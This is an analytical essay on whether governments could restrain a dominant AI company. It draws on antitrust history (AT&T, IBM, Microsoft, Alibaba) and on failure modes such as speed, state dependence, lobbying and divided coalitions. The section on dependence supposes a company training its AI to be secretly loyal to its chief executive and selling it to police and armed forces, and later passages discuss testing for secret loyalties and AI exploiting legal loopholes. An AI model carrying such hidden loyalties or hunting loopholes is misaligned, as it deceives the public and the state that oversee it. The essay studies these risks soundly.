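Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on those patents. They counted citations, which roughly track follow-on inventions because a new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on. They matched Bell patents with others from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before 1949. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. Other companies then began to cite the Bell patents more, with an increase of 17 percent over the first five years. The increase was 32 percent for start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent for large, old companies.

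The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry, the market the lawsuit was about. A rival could now use AT&T's patents to make a telephone, but AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. Elsewhere the effect was large. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the lawsuit had allowed an independent American semiconductor industry "to really get started", because Bell Labs had invented the transistor. When Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) published a version of the study in an economics journal, they again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

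The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. William Baxter, who ran its antitrust division from 1981, resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. They became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984, 35 years after the government first tried to break up AT&T.

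The 1984 break-up opened the market for telephone equipment to competitors, which the 1956 patent licences had not done. The local companies could now choose their suppliers, and the share of their equipment that came from Western Electric fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 percent compared with similar fields, or about 1,065 patents a year. AT&T and its successors filed 24 percent fewer patents, but no fewer important ones. The different results of the licences and the break-up suggest that access to a leader's technology does little for competitors if the leader also controls the customers. An order to publish an AI model's weights could do little for competitors for the same reason if the developer's own applications had become the only practical way to reach users.

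Mergers among the regional companies partly reversed the break-up, and in 2005 one of those companies bought AT&T and took its name. The combined company now competes with other national networks.

### IBM

IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used before personal computers. The US government put IBM's share at about 70 percent. According to Stanford University, IBM defined the market more widely and argued that its share of the hundred largest computer companies' revenue had fallen from nearly 60 percent to 40 percent over twenty years. IBM's revenue of about $7.2 billion around 1970 equalled roughly 0.7 percent of American GDP.

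The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 and asked the court to break the company up. The trial began in 1975 and lasted six years. IBM called 856 witnesses, and one government witness testified for more than six months. On 8 January 1982, the day he announced the AT&T settlement, Baxter dropped the case as "without merit". The case had cost the Justice Department $1 million to $2 million a year, according to Levy and Weizer in *System Error*. Time's *The Colossus That Works* reported that IBM had spent several hundred million dollars on legal fees.

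The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020) that the lawsuit changed the industry even though the government never won it. His best evidence is about software, which IBM used to supply together with its computers for a single price. This left little room for other companies to sell software. In late 1968, with the lawsuit approaching, IBM's general counsel warned that the company would lose if it had to defend this practice. In June 1969, IBM began to lease 17 programs separately, which helped to create an independent software industry.

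Wu also thinks the lawsuit influenced IBM's personal computer, launched in 1981. The team that designed it bought most of the parts from other companies, mainly to save time. IBM also let Microsoft sell the computer's operating system to other manufacturers. One study that Wu cites attributes this decision partly to IBM's fear of antitrust trouble and partly to its bad experience of managing such software itself. In 1986, four years after the government dropped its case, IBM turned down a chance to buy 10 percent of Microsoft, again partly from fear of seeming too dominant.

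Compaq and other companies soon copied IBM's personal computer. IBM's main protection was its copyright in a small built-in program called the BIOS. Compaq's engineers wrote a program that did the same job without looking at IBM's code, so they didn't infringe the copyright. Compaq could then buy the operating system from Microsoft and the processor from Intel. IBM was the most valuable company in the world in 1984 and lost $8 billion in 1993. It still sells mainframes, but in 1997 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York agreed to phase out the last restrictions from an earlier settlement because IBM's market power had "substantially diminished" (*United States v. International Business Machines Corp*, 1997).

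It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuit caused, because IBM might have blundered anyway and cheap computers would have appeared without it. The lawsuit may also have hurt customers. Levy and Weizer argue that it raised computer prices, and one of Baxter's assistants told Time that IBM must have competed less aggressively because of it. When a dominant company holds back, rivals have a chance to grow, but customers may pay more in the meantime.

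### Microsoft

By the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. The company's revenue in 2000 was about $23 billion, or 0.2 percent of American GDP.

The Justice Department and twenty states sued Microsoft in May 1998, accusing it of illegally protecting Windows against Netscape's web browser, which might have let people run the same programs on any operating system. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. A year later, the appeals court in Washington agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but reversed the break-up order. Jackson had not held a proper hearing on the remedy, and he had secretly given interviews to reporters about the case. A settlement that a court approved in 2002 required Microsoft to let computer makers promote rival software and to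 share some technical information with competitors.

Windows lost its central place in computing because people began to use smartphones. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and the first phone with Google's Android followed in 2008. Microsoft had sold phone software for years, but few people used it, so few developers wrote apps for it. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase a year later. By 2017 more people were browsing the web with Android than with Windows.

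Microsoft kept its monopoly, and Windows still runs on most personal computers, but the company could no longer use it to control how people reached the internet. Microsoft still did very well and is now one of the largest suppliers of compute to AI developers. Some observers believe the court case made Microsoft too cautious to use Windows against Google while Google was small. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for AT&T because it concerns what Microsoft might have done but didn't.

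### Ant Group and Alibaba

Alibaba, China's best-known online retailer, handled about 62 percent of the goods sold through Chinese online retail platforms in 2019, according to the market regulator. Its revenue in the year to March 2021 was equivalent to about 0.7 percent of China's GDP. Its affiliate Ant Group ran Alipay, a payment app with a billion users, and had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans. Banks and other investors had provided about 98 percent of the money for these loans, so they bore most of the risk.

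Ant planned to begin trading on 5 November 2020 after what would have been the largest share sale in history, valuing the company at more than $300 billion. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day.

China's market regulator began investigating Alibaba on 24 December 2020. On 10 April 2021, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for preventing merchants from selling on rival platforms. Financial regulators made Ant restructure its lending business, and in January 2023 Jack Ma gave up control of Ant.

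Alibaba's market value fell by more than three-quarters in the two years after October 2020. Some of the fall was due to a slowing economy and competition from Pinduoduo, a cheaper online retailer that briefly became more valuable than Alibaba in late 2023. Both Alibaba and Ant are still in business, and Alibaba is one of China's leading AI developers.

The regulators had reasonable worries about Ant's loans and Alibaba's treatment of merchants, but the timing suggests that the speech mattered too. A state that can restrain a dominant company within days can use the same power to punish a critic just as quickly. Investors concluded that officials could ruin any technology company that annoyed them. Shares in other Chinese technology companies fell heavily, and by 2022 the government was trying to reassure investors.

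### Comparing the cases

| Company | Size near its peak | First limit to take effect | Time the state took | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Monopoly of British trade with Asia; later ruled two-thirds of India | A tax, then its own insolvency | 8 years from gaining Bengal's taxes to the Regulating Act; 93 to the end of its rule | Nothing after 1874 |
| Standard Oil | 90 percent of refining; less than 2 percent of national output | New oil fields and rivals | 21 years from Ohio's lawsuit to the break-up | More than thirty companies |
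| AT&T | 85 percent of telephone service; revenue 1.7 percent of GDP | Price regulation | 35 years from the first break-up lawsuit to the break-up | Seven regional companies and a smaller AT&T |
| IBM | 70 percent of mainframes; revenue 0.7 percent of GDP | Fear of the lawsuit, then copies of its personal computer | 13 years, without a verdict | A large company without a dominant position |
| Microsoft | Over 90 percent of PC operating systems; revenue 0.2 percent of GDP | The lawsuit, then phones | 4.5 years to a settlement with limits on its conduct | One of the world's most valuable companies |
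| Alibaba and Ant | 62 percent of sales on online platforms; Alibaba's revenue 0.7 percent of GDP | Orders from regulators | 10 days after the speech for Ant; under 4 months for Alibaba's fine | Both companies, with Ma out of control of Ant |

New technology and rivals often limited dominant companies more than courts did. Standard Oil had lost much of its market share by the time it was broken up, and IBM and Microsoft lost their central positions without a break-up. In the recent cases against Google and Meta, judges cited new competitors as a reason for restraint. AT&T is the clearest exception, because patent licences and decades of regulation hardly weakened its hold on telephone equipment, but the break-up did. The effects of competition and legal action are also hard to separate. The companies that copied IBM's computer relied on Microsoft's right to sell them its software, a right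 IBM might not have granted without the lawsuit against it.

None of the companies openly defied a final order from its home government and got away with it, though governments did not always win. The American government dropped its case against IBM and failed to break up Microsoft, but its own officials and judges decided those outcomes. The Defense Department saved AT&T from a break-up in the 1950s. Standard Oil escaped much of the effect of Ohio's order for years by moving to New Jersey, which a company can do only if another government will accept it.

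Governments abroad were less able to limit dominant companies. The East India Company overthrew the Nawab of Bengal, and the Dutch East India Company had earlier conquered much of what is now Indonesia. Both had charters from their home states that let them wage war, and they ruled people thousands of miles from the parliaments and courts that could restrain them. The table would look very different if it listed contests between powerful foreign companies and weak states.

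Every company in the table except the East India Company had revenue below 2 percent of its home country's output. Robins puts the surplus of the East India Company's imports from Asia over its exports at 3.5 percent of British GDP in 1800, so its total sales were probably higher. Several of the companies had enormous market power, and AT&T controlled something that nearly every business needed, but none came close to producing half of its home country's output. The table therefore shows how governments dealt with companies much smaller than the economy around them, and it isn't evidence about whether a government could restrain a company that produced a third or a half of national output.

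### Problems with the sample

These are famous cases chosen after the fact, and many are famous because the company fell or the state took it to court. A company that quietly stays dominant attracts less attention. For example, ASML has been the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines for years, and no court has tried to break it up. A fair test would list the most powerful companies in, say, 1900 and 1950 and follow all of them.

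Six cases would prove little even if they had been drawn at random. If each dominant company had a 39 percent chance of successfully defying its home state, there would still be a 5 percent chance that none of the six would succeed ((1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05). Six cases without a successful defiance are therefore compatible with a risk that high. The true risk is probably much lower, because few dominant companies of any kind have defied a strong home state, but that conclusion comes from general history, not from the table.

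The companies also sold products that make up a limited part of what people buy. Past a certain point, a telephone company can only grow as fast as demand for telephones. Even if Standard Oil had owned every well, refinery and petrol station in the United States in 1909, it would have accounted for 2 percent of national output. Pay for work is more than half of income, so a company that sold a substitute for human labour in general would have a far larger market.

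These companies' products also could not improve themselves. Bell Labs was probably the best industrial laboratory in the world, with about 6,000 employees in 1950, but it had only around 1 percent of American scientists and engineers, and some of its people left to start competitors. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, set up a semiconductor company in California in the mid-1950s, and eight of his employees soon left to found another. An AI company whose models did most of the world's research on AI would depend much less on people who could leave.

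## How the limits could fail

A company that escapes one limit may still be stopped by another, but this is less likely if the limits tend to fail together. As an invented example, suppose four limits each have a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four fail in 0.16 percent of cases. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance of extremely fast AI progress, during which each limit fails 80 percent of the time. Even if each limit's overall chance of failing stays at 20 percent, the chance that all four fail rises to about 2.1 percent, about thirteen times the figure for independent failures. Fast growth, dependence on one company's AI and political influence could each weaken several limits at once, and some limits also weaken each other.

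### Speed

The table shows how large a company would be by the time each limit took effect. The company starts at Anthropic's size, a little under 0.03 percent of world output, and the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year. Rivals and officials start to respond immediately.

| Limit | Time needed | Share of world output at 70 percent growth | At 2.4-fold growth | At tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
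| Emergency takeover, as with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 | 2 months | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Imitation by open-weight developers | 6 months | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from first draft to taking effect | 22 months | 0.07% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| Google search case, from complaint to final judgment | 5.1 years | 0.4% | 2% | Over 50% |
| AT&T, from the 1974 lawsuit to the break-up | 9.1 years | 3% | 38% | Over 50% |

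At 70 percent growth, every limit would take effect in time. At 2.4-fold growth, a break-up that took as long as AT&T's would come when the company already produced more than a third of world output. At tenfold growth, both antitrust cases would end too late, but an ordinary law would still take effect in time.

However, officials rarely act immediately. If nobody acts until the company produces 5 percent of world output, or about $6 trillion a year, it will reach half of world output in 5.9 years if it grows 70 percent a year, 3.5 years if it grows 2.4-fold a year, and 1.3 years if it grows tenfold a year. A case as long as Google's would then end too late at 2.4-fold growth, and a law that took as long as New York's would come too late at tenfold growth. Only imitation and emergency seizure would still be quick enough at all three rates.

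Even those two limits could fail. If AI research accelerates, a six-month lag may leave a rival with a much larger gap in capability, and officials can't use emergency powers against a danger they haven't noticed. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may not work at the speed of AI.

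Antitrust and ordinary legislation come too late only if the company sustains very fast growth or officials wait until it is huge. Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 2.4-fold a year by autumn 2026. A growing AI company also needs data centres, which are hard to hide and increasingly unpopular. In November 2026, American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Such bans would slow the leader, but they could also protect it, because newcomers would struggle to find compute while the leader kept what it had already contracted.

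### Dependence

Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a state could become unable to restrain an AI company because it needs the company's product. People will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it to fix vulnerabilities as fast as other people's AI can find them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud, and police may need AI surveillance and drones to prevent murders by drone. Every country's armed forces would eventually depend on AI to defend against other countries' forces.

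As long as several companies sell similar models, a government can switch suppliers or use one company's model to check another's. Cotra worries that AI will greatly speed up AI research, turning a lead of a few months into a huge gap in capability. Other companies' models might then be too weak to detect what the leader's AI was doing, and people would have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

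A company in that position could train its AI to be secretly loyal to the chief executive, then sell it to the police and armed forces. Or it could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Selling secretly disloyal AI would hardly be lawful, but a company could gain these options without breaking any law.

Developers already use models before anyone else can. Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. But no government yet depends on one developer in the way Cotra describes. Even the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. A state can also defend itself without AI, for example by cutting off a data centre's electricity, though this would be much harder if hospitals and banks ran on the same data centre.

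### Would Cotra's remedies work?

Cotra proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use internally. Developers sometimes refuse to sell for competitive reasons. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Brookings describes this as a dominant supplier using a "kill switch", although Windsurf could still buy models from Anthropic's competitors. *AI Neutrality* (2026), which includes sample legislation, treats AI models as platforms on which other companies build. A neutrality rule could protect companies like Windsurf, but it would need to cover unreleased models to achieve what Cotra proposes.

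The duty to sell would stop a company from having sole use of its best model, but the company could still use far more of it than anyone else. If it had enough compute to run 10 million copies and sold access to 1 million of them, it would keep 9 million for itself. The duty would need rules on quantity as well as price. A duty to sell could also be dangerous, since a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities would be useful to criminals. A safer version would require the company to sell such a model only to governments and vetted organisations, so the state could still use it to defend itself.

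Regulators would also have to know which models a company was using. According to IAPS, California, New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require reports on the risks of internal use, but a report doesn't give anyone access to the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that internal systems could fall outside American and European rules because the scope of those rules is ambiguous. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests a milder measure, which is to make companies disclose more about their internal models. This is meant to make racing towards AI that improves itself less profitable, without requiring a regulator to judge whether each model is safe. Disclosure might work partly by showing rivals what is possible, but it wouldn't help a rival that lacked the compute to catch up.

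Cotra's second remedy is to train models to obey the law before they obey the company, and to make it hard for anyone inside the company to change this secretly. A model that followed the law would refuse to help the company's chief executive stage a coup. But it would still help the company buy up compute, enter new industries and undercut its competitors, since all of these can be legal. The remedy therefore does little to stop a company from becoming economically dominant, though it could make such a company much less dangerous.

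LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* raises the related problem that the law always has gaps, and a clever AI would be good at finding them. Using a loophole is legal by definition, so a duty to obey the law can't prevent it. Someone would also have to decide what a model should do when two countries' laws conflict or a court has not yet ruled.

Both remedies need an outside body to check that companies comply, and that body could give the government too much power. Hadshar points out that testing models for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to seize power, but would also stop a well-meaning company from adding a mechanism to disable its AI if a government abused it. Having the outside body report to Congress and the courts as well as the president would reduce this danger.

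### The balance between AI companies and the state

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that governments need the leading AI developers as partners, and may be unprepared for what they build, because the developers understand the technology better than the officials who regulate it. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, though much of the private money pays for things other than research. Segal also thinks large technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

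Segal sees no stable balance between AI companies and the American state, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence. In China, he thinks the Communist Party is clearly in command, and that this stability helps the country compete. He advises American officials to build strong relations with the companies and support innovation, because a politicised relationship could slow progress and make other countries distrust American AI. This is reasonable advice if the main danger is falling behind China, but if it is a company that the state can't restrain, officials who are close to that company may be slow to notice or admit the problem.

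### Lobbying and election money

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Politicians supply it in return for votes and money. The industry usually wins because a few companies share the gains while the costs fall on millions of people. If a rule costs each of 130 million households $10 a year and five companies gain $260 million each, every company can afford a team of lobbyists, but hardly any household will spend a day fighting the rule. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to regulate. Capture can also happen because the regulator relies on the industry for information or because its staff hope to work there later.

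AI companies are spending more on lobbying, but it is still cheap for them. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent in a year. Anthropic alone took in that much revenue every hour. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

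They spent far more on the congressional elections of November 2026. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups beforehand, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

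The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections.

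The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for the Democratic nomination in a New York City district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a smaller group that backs supporters of AI and data centre regulation, won all six of its races.

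These results are only weak evidence about how much influence money can buy. Democrats did very well nationally, so many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost anyway. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races. Donations in safe seats can't change who wins, but they can earn a politician's goodwill. They also make a group's win record look better than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

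A dominant company might also have more success than the 2026 networks, which partly cancelled each other out, because it would have no equally rich opponent. It could also spend far more, since Anthropic took in $79 million roughly every ten hours. Amodei has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, and he and his co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). But the pledge doesn't bind their competitors or prevent the founders from running their company.

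### When the state protects the company

Officials could also protect the company from rivals, courts and voters in return for its help. The company would supply intelligence, weapons and tax revenue, and the government would supply contracts, electricity and legal protection. The company would not be politically dominant by the definition used here, because the state could still make it obey, but officials would have little desire to do so. The Defense Department protected AT&T in this way in the 1950s.

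Hadshar imagines a future in which elections continue but matter less. Political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates. The candidates compete mainly over how much money to give voters who no longer have jobs, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. This could happen without anyone abolishing democracy, and many voters may be content because they are getting richer.

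There were signs of such cooperation in 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also backed the rapid construction of data centres despite local opposition. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Congress can still pass binding rules, but companies can now argue that the voluntary standards make them unnecessary.

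However, the same administration had blacklisted Anthropic and forced it to withdraw its best models. It also opposed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, although some senators had tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An alliance with the president would also have to contend with the courts, the states and Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

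### When one limit weakens another

States and companies can increase or reduce each other's power. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives an example of each.

| | Increases the other's power | Reduces the other's power |
|---|---|---|
| State's actions | The Trump administration removed AI safety rules and backed Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres | The EU makes large platforms undergo audits and fines those that break its rules |
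| Company's actions | DeepSeek censors topics for the Chinese state and supplies AI for its public services and surveillance | Meta's recommendation algorithms helped Russian operatives to influence American voters |

The Meta example is weaker than the others because a foreign state was using the company's platforms, and Singh and Reuel accept that a company's intentions are hard to judge. Many policies belong in more than one cell. For example, American controls on chip exports reduce Nvidia's sales but help American AI developers by making it harder for Chinese developers to catch up.

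Those controls therefore weaken imitation as a limit on the leading American companies. They did not stop DeepSeek from releasing R1 in January 2025, but a shortage of chips makes it harder to train the next model and run it for customers. Security rules that help a leader keep its methods secret also make imitation harder. A government may want both to keep dangerous AI away from its adversaries, but it should then expect to rely more on antitrust law, taxes and price rules.

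Fear of China also makes those other limits harder to use. Singh and Reuel list protection from antitrust law as one way states strengthen their national champions. Officials may hesitate to break up a company if they think China will overtake the pieces. Patenting in American telecommunications rose after the AT&T break-up, which suggests that this fear can be mistaken. But AI companies need enormous amounts of compute, so splitting one up could slow research in a way that splitting a telephone company did not.

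Taxes and public shareholdings can also conflict with regulation, because a government that depends on AI profits has a reason to protect them. Competition can conflict with safety. Cotra considered trying to keep several companies at the same level so that none could dominate, but noted that a close race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. A government could reduce this conflict by requiring every developer to do the same safety work, though the cost might drive some of them out of the market.

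### Could everyone else combine against the leader?

Nearly everyone loses if one company becomes dominant, so rivals, customers, suppliers, employees and foreign states all have a reason to stop it. Together they would be far stronger than the company until very late in its growth. Hadshar accepts that this is a serious objection to her fears, but doubts that these groups would manage to coordinate.

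Customers would find it hard to organise a boycott. Suppose ten large customers each gain $1 billion a year from the leader's model but would each lose $3 billion a year if the leader became dominant, and that a boycott would prevent this only if at least eight took part. A customer that expects fewer than seven others to join would give up $1 billion for nothing. If it expects eight or nine others to join, it can keep its $1 billion and still avoid the $3 billion loss. It gains from joining only if exactly seven others do. The customers could solve this by signing an agreement that takes effect once eight have signed, or a government could order them all to take part.

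Competitors that agreed to boycott a supplier could face an antitrust suit, like the one AP reported over the alleged AI slowdown. Rivals face less legal risk if they act separately, for instance by releasing open-weight models or cutting prices. Governments don't need an antitrust exemption to cooperate with each other.

Suppliers are better placed because there are so few of them. ASML, TSMC or Nvidia could seriously delay a leading AI company's expansion by refusing to supply it, and so could the cloud companies that rent it data centres, once their contracts allowed. They would lose a lot of revenue, but they have a commercial reason to keep several AI developers in business, since a single dominant buyer could force down the price of chips and compute.

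Employees have power only while the company needs them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. Employees could use the same power to restrain a chief executive. Once AI does most of the research, a similar threat would achieve much less. Hadshar makes the same point about workers in general: almost everyone can now withhold valuable labour, but that gives them power only while their labour is needed.

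Foreign states could bar the company from their markets or seize its local assets, and the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could restrict sales by ASML and TSMC. But they might face American opposition while relying on the company's AI for their own defence. A coalition of these states therefore needs reliable information about the company's unreleased models, and its members need alternatives to the company's products before the dispute begins.

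The leader would also try to divide its opponents. Hadshar expects powerful AI companies to offer others what they want in exchange for being left alone. The leader wouldn't have to win over everyone. If it promised shares to a chip supplier, low prices to its largest customers and data centres to a few governments, a coalition that needed all of them would fall apart.
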